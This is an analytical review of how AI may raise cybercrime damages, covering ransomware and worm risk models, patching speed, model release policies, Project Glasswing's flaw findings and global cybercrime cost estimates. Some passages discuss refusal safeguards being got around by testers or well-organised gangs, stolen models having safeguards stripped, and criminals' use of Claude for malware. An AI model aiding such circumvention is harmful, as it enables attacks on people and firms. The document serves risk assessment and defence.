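Murray and colleagues anticipated the problem and chose benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. They also suggest extending the curve beyond the hardest task. But once a benchmark is saturated, its scores can't be used to determine how far along the extended curve a new model belongs. Extrapolation also assumes that the next improvement will matter about as much as the last one, but several experts in the pilot saw a jump in usefulness at the fourth challenge.

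The only lasting solution is to replace the benchmarks regularly and ask the experts again. Murray and colleagues accept that their models will need constant updating and hope that simulated experts will make this affordable. Relying on simulated experts would make their accuracy much more important, and so far the evidence for it comes mostly from comparisons with a small number of humans.

### Whether the test fits the step

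Some of the links between benchmarks and steps are very weak. In the ransomware model, scores on Cybench's cryptography puzzles are used to help estimate how well a gang negotiates. Murray and colleagues reason that stronger encryption might give the gang more leverage, but they admit that neither of the model's two benchmarks suits this factor.

The human experts disagreed more about negotiation than about almost any other step. One argument was that older language models improved at all skills together, so a model that was good at programming was also good at negotiating. Developers now train models heavily on technical problems, which can improve their programming without improving their writing. If so, hacking scores have become less reliable for predicting how well a model can do the other parts of an attack, such as negotiation.

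This weak link has little effect on the small-firm estimate. Keeping the average ransom at its original $165,000 would lower the estimated loss with October 2025 AI by only about 5%. It matters more for attacks such as phishing, where the main task is deceiving people.

SaferAI replies that the experts do not have to take the tasks literally. They are asked to imagine what else an AI could do if it could solve a given task. Murray and colleagues agree that studies of people using AI would be better evidence, but these are expensive, soon go out of date and are sometimes impossible. For example, no one can recruit a state's best hackers to spy on a weapons company for a study. Researchers can also use a benchmark to describe an AI model that does not exist yet, by assuming a higher score.

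These are good reasons to use benchmarks where nothing better exists, but the disagreement seen in the pilot remains, because experts still have to guess how solving a benchmark puzzle relates to committing a crime. For a step with no relevant test, leaving the benchmark out and asking the experts directly would be more transparent.

### Many steps or few

Splitting an attack into steps makes each probability easier to estimate, but multiplying the estimates can magnify errors. The small-firm ransomware model has nine steps that can fail. If the experts overestimate the chance of success at every step by 10%, the result is too high by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. If the errors are equally large but unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.1³, or 1.3. The experts are likely to share misconceptions, and so err in the same direction, when they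 all look at the same benchmark tasks.

The structure of the model can also be wrong. If every listed step has to succeed, adding a step that attackers can skip makes the estimate too low. An unnecessary step with an 80% chance of success would cut the expected loss by a fifth. Leaving out an alternative route into the network would also make the estimate too low.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in how finely to divide an attack into steps. Detailed models help identify which steps matter most, where defenders should concentrate and which tests would reduce the uncertainty. But someone who estimates the whole attack can draw on knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, including routes that are not in any diagram. When experts estimate small steps separately, each may imagine a different method, and the combined figures may not describe any real attack. SaferAI therefore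 avoids splitting a step when data on its overall success exist.

They also tested whether expert review catches errors. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to spot than a set of estimates that are all slightly too high.

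Halstead and Righetti prefer few parameters because data on worms are scarce and researchers have to make another choice for each factor they add. SaferAI's ranges do not suggest that more detail has made its estimates more precise. The top of its 90% interval for small-firm ransomware is about 100 or 200 times the bottom, depending on the level of AI. The ratio for the worm model is between 10 and 100.

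SaferAI's approach does have one clear advantage in structure. It includes the number of attackers as a separate factor, which the worm model lacks.

The two approaches also suit different risks. Ransomware gangs attack every week, so analysts can estimate how often they try and succeed. A kind of attack that does not happen yet has zero attempts, and multiplying that by any amount of AI help still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this limit, and none of their nine models covers a worm. They also acknowledge that their method handles rare disasters poorly because it asks experts about average losses, whereas most of the expected damage from worms comes from a few very large attacks.

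The dollar figures are not directly comparable either. SaferAI estimates the increase in damage over a world without useful AI, while Halstead and Righetti estimate the increase over a world with the AI that existed at the time of their survey. SaferAI's figure therefore includes damage from help that criminals may already be getting from AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the comparisons between steps and scenarios more useful. For common crimes, the proportional increase may be the most useful output. An analyst who knows roughly what a crime costs each year could multiply that figure by the estimated increase without knowing how many gangs there are or how often each attacks.

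## How defenders and release rules change the estimate

The worm model's main figure is incomplete because its formula counts what attackers gain from AI but has no term for defence. An AI model that finds flaws for hackers can also find them for the companies that write the software. Halstead and Righetti discuss defence separately. They expect a capable AI model to raise the risk of worms for about two weeks to three months after its release, and think it could either raise or lower the risk after that.

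Including defence in the estimate could change AI's net effect from raising expected damage to lowering it. In the earlier illustration from the authors' medians, expected damage rose from $1.6 billion a year to $2.3 billion if AI helped class 2 hackers only with exploits, and to $9.6 billion if it also removed the other obstacles. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of all worm damage, including damage from states that can already attack, the two higher totals would fall to about $1.1 billion and $4.8 billion. AI would lower expected damage in the first case, and in the second it would add $3.2 billion instead of $8 billion. To cancel the increase completely, defenders would have to prevent about 28% of the damage in the first case and 83% in the second.

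Halstead and Righetti do not estimate such a percentage, because they think there are no good data on anything it depends on. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI would affect each. Some nearly contradict each other. For example, attackers are thought to have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, but also the disadvantage because they have to get through every defence. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The question is narrower for worms, because the damage depends largely on how long a flaw stays exploitable on millions of machines.

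### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

Once someone finds a flaw, attackers try to write an exploit before vendors write a patch and users install it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Faster exploit writing mostly helps attackers, who can start from a published patch because it shows where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, and it finished the first one 31 minutes after the patch came out. Faster patch writing helps defenders, and AI may be as good at writing patches as exploits, since both tasks draw on general coding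 ability.

Installing patches is the slow step, because some machines can't go offline for an update and companies often test each patch first in case it breaks other software. AI can help less with this than with writing code, so Halstead and Righetti think policy decisions will affect it more.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the contest as a race. At any time after a flaw becomes public,

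share of machines open to attack = chance that an exploit exists × share of machines without the patch

The data run up to about 2017. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, the share of machines open to attack peaks after 55 days. By then about 52% of these flaws have an exploit and 78% of machines lack the patch, so the share is 41%. After a year it is still 8.5%.

Writing patches faster would change little, because installing them takes much longer. Vendors already have a patch for nearly four-fifths of flaws when the flaws become public, and they need about a month on average to patch the rest. Averaged over all flaws, this delay is about a week. The average machine takes 144 days to install a patch once it exists.

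The next table shows how long the average machine stays exposed, meaning unpatched while an exploit exists. It applies Lohn and Jackson's figures to a flaw whose patch is ready on the first day.

| | Average installation delay of 144 days | Average installation delay of 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits appear at the historical rate | 85 days | 11 days |
| Exploits appear at once | 144 days | 29 days |

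Instant exploits lengthen the exposure by about 70%, but if users also installed patches five times faster, it would fall to a third of its historical level. Lohn and Jackson therefore think that tools for installing patches could help more than tools for writing them. The bottom row is a worst case, since attackers are unlikely to write an exploit for every flaw.

### How long the dangerous period lasts

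Patching is probably faster now than in Lohn and Jackson's data. One of their sources, covering 2008 to 2014, found that it took 129 to 799 days, depending on the program, for 90% of users to install a patch. Microsoft's figures from 2020 and 2021 suggest that 80% to 90% of Windows patches are installed within a week to a month. In 2021, when attackers were breaking into Microsoft's email servers, owners had patched more than 92% of them after 23 days. That is probably faster than usual, because the owners knew about the attacks.

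From this evidence, Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. They base their estimate of the dangerous period on this guess, which implies an average delay of 7 to 39 days on Lohn and Jackson's curve.

A worm could still do a great deal of damage after 90% of machines have been patched. If a program runs on a billion machines, 100 million would still be unpatched, ten times as many as an elite exploit has to reach. On the same curve, reaching 99% takes twice as long as reaching 90%, or one to six months. NotPetya appeared 105 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, later than even the three-month upper estimate for reaching 90%.

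The estimate also assumes that defenders know about the flaw. An attacker who finds one that nobody else knows about has no deadline for using it, and each new AI model may uncover more of these flaws. If better models keep arriving every few months, the short periods of extra risk will overlap.

The period may be too short, however, for the attackers in Elite Exploit Uplift. They need three months of full-time work to develop an exploit, and by then most users would have patched any flaw that defenders found at the same time as the attackers. Unless AI lets them work much faster, these attackers depend on flaws that defenders missed.

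These patching figures all predate 2026, when the number of patches rose sharply. Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft's October updates alone contained more fixes than the company had issued in all of 2020, its previous record year. By then Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws in 2026, and it credits language models with finding many of them. Home computers can install such a batch automatically, but corporate security teams have to test far more changes than before. They can start with the most urgent, since only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. But fixes also give attackers clues, so this many fixes could put unpatched machines at greater risk for a while, even though they make software safer in the long run.

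### What defenders may gain later

Developers can use AI to test a program before they release it, when attackers usually cannot examine it. As tested software replaces older versions, attackers should have fewer flaws to find. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti think the benefit could begin 6 to 12 months after the AI tools appear. But old software can stay in use much longer. Microsoft planned to end free updates for Windows 10 in October 2025 and has since extended them to October 2027.

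A more basic objection is that the flaws may not run out. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of flaws that testers find each week as

*R* = *C* × *t*^(−α)

Here *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, *C* is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. Simple tools that feed a program randomly altered input have an α of 2 to 4 and find almost nothing new after a few months. People who look for flaws to earn rewards have an α of about 0.4. Starting from six flaws a week, they would still find one every two weeks after ten years. An AI with the same starting rate and an α of 0.04 would still find nearly five a week.

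If language models search in this more creative way, a developer can't remove every flaw before release, and a model released a year later may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people and automated tools had overlooked for 27 years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that a fast tester may be more useful to defenders than a creative one, because it finds more flaws before release without adding to the supply of discoverable flaws for years afterwards.

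Developers can also remove code that attackers could reach, which protects users even from flaws nobody has found. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attempt by Anthropic to do this for 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works".

Fixing flaws in existing software helps most if defenders find the same ones as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, defenders fix 90 of them, and an attacker finds ten. If the two searches are unrelated, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one of the attacker's ten is unfixed. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws first, all ten may already be fixed. Halstead and Righetti see some reason to think automation will increase the overlap, but attackers can use different models or instruct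 them differently.

Anthropic's disclosure policy is some evidence for overlap in the flaws that different people find. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish the details after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic is making it because AI makes other people more likely to find the same flaws, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A shorter deadline puts pressure on developers to release a patch sooner, but if they miss it, attackers may learn about the flaw before a patch exists.

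A major attack may also push people to improve their defences, as the early worms did. Those improvements would not reduce the damage from the first attack, which is all the worm model counts. They can also take a long time. Automatic patching in Windows XP came five years after Melissa, and NotPetya could still use the exploit WannaCry had used weeks earlier.

### Three release policies

How much each side gains also depends on who can use the model. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents to compare three policies, assuming that AI had reached Elite Exploit Uplift.

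| Policy | Who can use the model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download and modify it | None |
| Restricted access | The public, through the company's servers | The model refuses to find flaws or write exploits, and the company aims to close any general way around the refusals within two weeks |
| Early access for defenders | Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters get the full model, and the public gets the restricted one | The same as for restricted access, but after four months the company publishes the weights without safeguards |

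The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm costing at least $10 billion would be less likely under restricted access or early access than under open weights. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected only a small effect. They also reached no consensus on which policy would work best.

Part of the disagreement concerns which attackers matter. Respondents thought that restricted access would mainly stop hobbyists and individual hackers. The survey's description of the safeguards supports this, because five testers could not find a general way around the refusals in a week but ten could in two months. RAND describes a class 3 operation as ten professionals working for several months, so a well-organised gang could probably get past the safeguards. Many respondents also worried that a skilled group would steal the model, remove its safeguards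 and sell exploits to others. Someone who expects most of the added risk to come from amateurs will therefore rate restricted access much more highly than someone who expects it to come from gangs and states.

Restricting access also hinders defenders. Security researchers make many of the same requests as criminals, and companies can't easily tell them apart, so refusals block both. Researchers have long shared hacking tools openly because defenders learn from them too. Open weights give defenders the full benefit of a model, but they also give it to every attacker.

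Early access is meant to help defenders before the model is published. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have so much software to check and may find more flaws than they can fix. A flaw that users have patched stays patched, so publishing the model afterwards would not cancel the benefit, although some respondents argued that it would. But if the model can keep finding new flaws for years, as Lohn and Jackson's creative testers do, the head start removes only some of the flaws attackers could later find.

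The survey's restricted-access scenario, which assumed that no open-weight model would be meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024, is out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5 on simulated networks, has been free to download since November. One company's safeguards are therefore less effective than respondents had to assume, because an attacker blocked by one model can download another.

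### Project Glasswing and the backlog of fixes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 150 vetted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software. That is many more organisations than in the survey's scenario. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects for flaws. In October it merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three levels of access, according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

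Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. By 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, with only 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. In the previous two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

This comparison makes the repair rate look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard and found that the company had reported only 5,087 of the flaws to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had released patches for 629 of those, or about 12%, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. Most of the other findings were still waiting for someone to check them. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates by hand and describes human checking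 as the bottleneck.

Many of the findings may also be less serious than they look. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six more as low-severity. In one analysis, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severely. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real, but they checked only about a sixth of the total, and the figure counts duplicates as valid. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in casting doubt on a rival source, but Cornelißen confirmed its basic counts.

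The ledger also shows how often several people find the same flaw. It listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck thinks others are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, which would support the argument that searches overlap. The jump may partly reflect record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

These figures may omit the results that matter most for worms. Elite exploits target very common software, much of it maintained by large companies, and the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Microsoft's record updates suggest that a company with enough staff can fix flaws quickly, though they don't show how many of those flaws Glasswing found. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than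 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Those issues may be easier to fix than flaws in public software, but the contrast with 629 open-source patches is consistent with repairs going faster when one organisation controls both the code and the machines.

Defenders had about seven months between the start of Glasswing and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, nearly twice the head start in the survey. Even so, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This supports the respondents who thought four months was too short, at least for projects that depend on volunteers. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning that defenders had only a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). A head start will achieve more if defenders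 also have the money and people to check and repair flaws.

### How far ahead to count the costs

An estimate of damage also needs an end date. Halstead and Righetti argue that an AI company deciding when a model needs safeguards should count only the damage in the first 6 to 12 months after release. Their main reason is that open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers can switch to one without safeguards, so the company's own safeguards prevent little further damage.

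The lags of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, about five to seven months, fit this reasoning well.

Their other reason is that many AI rules cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, typically 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of skill by a factor of two to six each year, and each operation also becomes cheaper. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect some models below the limit to match today's best within a year.

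This holds only for models near the limit or for very fast progress. The rules set the limit in operations, not dollars, so cheaper computing lets more developers afford a large model but does not bring it under the limit. Suppose today's best model used five times the limit. An equally capable model would fall below the limit after 11 months if the number of operations needed fell sixfold each year, or after two years and four months if it halved each year.

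Six months also looks too short given how long an attack takes to prepare. A class 2 hacker in Elite Exploit Uplift needs up to three months for the exploit, and North Korea's hackers spent at least three months on the rest of WannaCry. A lone hacker who took as long on both would be ready only at the end of the six months, so the estimate would leave out most of the attacks it was meant to count. A twelve-month period would include many of them. It would also include some of the benefit from software that developers had tested with AI, which Halstead and Righetti expect to begin after 6 to 12 months.

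The argument works best for one company that can't influence its competitors. If every company assumes that others will soon release something just as dangerous, none of them counts the damage after the first year, even though they cause it together. The argument is also weaker for a company that publishes the weights of the most capable model, because its own release ends the delay. A government that can set rules for all developers has reason to count damage for as long as those rules could postpone it.

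## What all cybercrime costs and whether AI's share can be measured

Fraud, theft and extortion happen every day and together cost far more than worms, which are rare. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, or fifty times the cost of the NotPetya attack. On that estimate, a 2% rise in ordinary cybercrime would add $10 billion a year, the top of Halstead and Righetti's central range for AI-enabled worms. Criminals could cause that rise without any new abilities, by doing slightly more of what they already do.

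GovAI published the $500 billion figure so that AI developers could multiply it by the percentage that AI adds to cybercrime. It left that percentage, which is much harder to find, to later research.

### Why published totals differ so widely

Estimates of the total annual cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. GovAI's review covers 27 of them. The original sources published only seven of these totals, and the reviewers calculated the other 20 from narrower data.

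The low figures usually cover one kind of crime. A UN estimate of $27 billion to $37 billion, for example, covers the income of scam centres in ten South-East Asian countries.

The highest figures estimate potential losses from cybercrime, not actual ones. A 2018 RAND report used three models. One starts from what about 50 Dutch companies said they could lose, and gives $799 billion. Another treats everything companies own as exposed, including cornfields, and gives $10.1 trillion. Neither accounts for the probability of an attack. The third uses a database of about 900 recorded incidents. It calculates the share of revenue each victim lost and applies those shares to whole industries, as if every company had suffered an attack bad enough to enter the database. The result is $22.5 trillion, about a fifth of world output. RAND was exploring possible losses, so the people who quote its figures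 as actual losses are the ones making the mistake.

Other high totals come from the security industry, which has a commercial reason to publish large numbers. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. GovAI's reviewers found no published method behind a similar total from the security company eSentire.

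An estimate based on complaints to the FBI falls between these extremes. Victims, most of them American, reported losing $16.6 billion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that victims report a tenth of losses and that cybercrime is proportional to GDP. World GDP is 3.8 times US GDP, so global losses would be 16.6 × 10 × 3.8, or about $631 billion. If victims reported 90% of losses, the total would be only $70 billion. The tenfold correction may be too large, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain.

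### How GovAI reaches $500 billion

A victim survey avoids most of the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people or companies whether criminals have harmed them and how much it cost. GovAI's total combines one survey of businesses, one of individuals and an estimate of spending on defence. The total covers fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud.

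The business figure comes from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as losing money or files. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $727 per firm, counting those that nobody attacked. The rest of the calculation is

$727 × 3 × 1.43 million firms × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

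which Lukosiute and colleagues round to $200 billion. The 3 allows for incidents other than the worst one, the 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales Britain's economy up to the world's.

The multiplier of 3 is a guess, and the global figure depends heavily on it. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the figure would be $60 billion. Firms that noticed an attack had about 20 a year on average, and if all 20 had cost as much as the worst, the figure would be $1.2 trillion. A multiplier near the low end is reasonable, because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its loss. The multiplier of 1.8 looks too high, because it treats government spending, 44% of British GDP, as the public sector's share of the economy, when much of that money goes to households as pensions and benefits. The survey may also miss very large losses, since fewer than 80 firms with 250 or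 more employees gave cost data.

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey that asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. They multiply the share of people who suffered each crime by the average loss. For instance, 1.08% had lost money to bank or card fraud, at an average of $3,546, which comes to $38 per adult. All six crimes come to $49, and the calculation continues

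$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and the 0.30 is the share of cybercrimes against individuals that the six kinds represent. The answers of about 108 victims of bank and card fraud therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the worldwide estimate. The 0.30 is also doubtful, because the paper's own table lists the share as 14% for 2024, reflecting growth in scams the survey did not ask about. Using 14% would raise individuals' losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion.

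Defence spending is the roughest part of the estimate. Three market-research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues use $200 billion and assume that half of it pays for repairs after attacks, which the business survey already counts. That leaves $100 billion for prevention.

The three parts in *Global Cybercrime Damages* add up to $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. *Net Losses*, an older study by the Washington research institute CSIS and the security company McAfee, estimated more than $400 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* is more useful because it shows each step, so readers can change the ones they doubt.

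The total leaves out most lost sales, stolen trade secrets and damage to reputations. These made up much of NotPetya's cost, so the total is not directly comparable with the worm estimates. It also leaves out the distress of victims and the suffering of people whom gangs force to work as scammers, perhaps 220,000 of them in Myanmar and Cambodia alone. But it counts prevention as a cost, so if companies respond to AI by buying better protection, the measured cost of cybercrime could rise while criminals steal less.

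### Could anyone see a 20% rise?

A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, which some AI companies' safety policies have treated as a catastrophic level of harm. The total would rise from $500 billion to $600 billion, which is well inside the interval. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such a rise directly from data on total damage.

The width of the interval is only part of the reason. Much of the uncertainty comes from multipliers, such as the 3 and the 32, that an analyst would use again the following year. Errors in them would affect both years' estimates in the same way, so repeating the calculation could reveal a rise in cybercrime even if the total were wrong by half. Random variation in the surveys and changes in what victims report are more serious obstacles to detecting a rise.

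Random variation in survey results can substantially change estimates of losses. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 19% of attacked firms had a bad outcome, compared with 16% a year earlier. The survey's summary describes the two figures as consistent, but in GovAI's formula that change alone would raise estimated business losses by 19%, or about $34 billion worldwide.

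Average costs vary even more, because most victims lose little and a few lose a great deal. If the 2,180 firms in the earlier survey were representative of British business, only about 150 of them had a bad outcome. If the standard deviation of those firms' costs was five times the average, the average would have a standard error of 5/√150, or about 41%. For a 20% rise between two years to equal two standard errors, each survey would need about 5,000 firms with a bad outcome, so it would have to question more than 70,000 firms.

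Complaint data have no sampling error, and they show a large rise in losses. Losses reported to the FBI reached $20.9 billion in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is 26% more than in 2024. With the new figure, GovAI's FBI-based calculation gives a world total of $793 billion, up $162 billion from $631 billion. But victims may have become more willing to report losses, and scams can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how criminals with little technical skill can now buy hacking tools and services, which had already enlarged the pool of attackers.

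British firms did not report a similar surge. The share that noticed an attack stayed at 43%, and the share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. But the interviews ended in December 2025, too early to show any effect of Claude Mythos Preview or later models.

Surveys in rich countries could also miss a rise in cybercrime elsewhere. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-enabled attacks to fall on small companies and on firms outside the United States, which have less access to the best defensive tools. GovAI's method assumes that losses follow GDP, so it would miss a shift of crime towards poorer countries.

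### Police figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the bureau's first annual internet crime report with a section on AI. It links AI to 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4.3% of all reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

These figures measure how often a complaint refers to AI. The FBI says they may be too low, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. They may also be too high as a measure of the harm AI caused, because many of the scammers would have stolen money without it. The complaints do not show which error is larger.

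Scaling the figures up does not solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies reported losses by about seven to allow for under-reporting, and estimates losses of $148 billion from all online crime against Americans and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)). AI's share is still about 4%, because the Federation applies the same multiplier to both.

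Interpol gives a far higher figure, attributing over half of cybercrime in Africa to AI (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*). Crime may differ between the two continents, but the gap between 4% and more than 50% suggests that the agencies are counting different things. Victims' complaints that mention a cloned voice are much rarer than crimes in which somebody used a chatbot at some stage.

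The FBI data also show that little of the money reported lost involves hacking skill. Investment scams caused the largest losses reported to IC3 in 2025, at $8.6 billion, or 41% of the total. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them a payment, was second at $3 billion. A 20% rise in total losses could therefore come from AI that is good at deceiving people, and tests of exploit development would not predict it.

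### What attackers ask AI to do

AI companies can see what criminals ask a model to do, which the police usually cannot. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that SaferAI also uses. Most of the help came early in an attack. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

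Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Anthropic's score adds its parts together, whereas a damage model multiplies them. If someone builds working malware but never releases it, the chance of an attack in a damage model is zero, so the expected loss is zero. The same person can still score up to 70 points for intent, skill and the model's help. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise from 33% to 56% therefore can't be converted into a rise in losses.

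The rise may not reflect a change among attackers. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They do report a shift towards work inside victims' networks, which is worrying, but nobody has matched the accounts to victims and counted what those victims lost.

### Counts of software flaws

The number of recorded software flaws is another possible sign of AI's effect on cybercrime, since AI now helps to find many of them. If the number recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400.

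Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws would double too, from 700 to 1,400. That number could grow further, because attackers would have had little time to use the flaws that became public late in the year.

Neither the count nor the share measures losses. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or a million. A newly recorded flaw has often been in the software for years, so better searching can raise the count without making software less safe. Recording a flaw can also be a step towards fixing it.

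### The attacks of October 2026

Individual cases give the clearest evidence of a change in attackers' costs. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, without further work from the hacker. The AI cost about $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

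That is what the attack cost the hacker. The victims' losses are unknown, and estimates based on the available averages vary widely. At the British survey's average of £8,260 per firm, 100 incidents would cost about $1 million. At the $6 million average in *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m* (Davison, 2026), they would cost $600 million. The British average is surely too low for a company like Deere, but the higher one may be far too high for a break-in that the victim noticed quickly.

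Even $600 million is only about 0.1% of the yearly cost of cybercrime. Adding $100 billion to that total would take around 170 campaigns of that size each year, or about three a week. The AI for all of them would cost less than $1 million, so its price would not stop criminals, but they would still have to turn each break-in into money by finding something worth stealing, negotiating a ransom or selling the access.

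In another attack that month, a hacker used an AI model to break into accounts at OpenCode, a coding platform. The attack affected 1.4% of users, and some lost as much as $1,700. Here the losses are at least partly known, but it is unclear whether a hacker could have done the same without AI.

### Breach costs, insurance and ransoms

Security companies report steep increases in AI-enabled attacks. According to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026), CrowdStrike found that such attacks had nearly doubled in a year. These counts rise when more attackers adopt AI, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

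Average costs per breach have a similar weakness. Davison reports that malicious breaches involving AI cost $6 million on average, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı* (2026) puts the average for data breaches at $4.99 million. The difference of about $1 million does not measure what AI added, because attackers who use AI may choose bigger companies, and a general average can include accidental leaks, which may be cheaper. A fair comparison would need similar victims and similar kinds of attack.

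Insurance claims are better evidence of cost because insurers have a reason to check the bills. But claims exclude victims without cover, and only 47% of British businesses say they have any cyber insurance. Claims also rise when more firms buy policies. Insurers could correct for this by tracking losses per policy, but they would still need to find out whether the attacker used AI and whether that made a difference.

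Ransom payments are easier to track, since analysts can trace cryptocurrency into known criminal wallets. The 2024 total that Murray and colleagues use to check their model, $813 million, is less than 0.2% of GovAI's $500 billion figure for all cybercrime. If ransoms tripled, the increase would be clear in the payment data but barely change the overall total. Narrow measures are therefore more likely to reveal an early effect of AI. They can still mislead, because payments fall when victims refuse to pay, even if attacks and repair costs rise.

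### What would show that AI caused a loss

All this evidence shows that criminals use AI, and some of it shows that they save money by doing so. To say that AI caused a loss, one also has to know what would have happened without it:

loss caused by AI = loss that occurred − loss that would have occurred without AI

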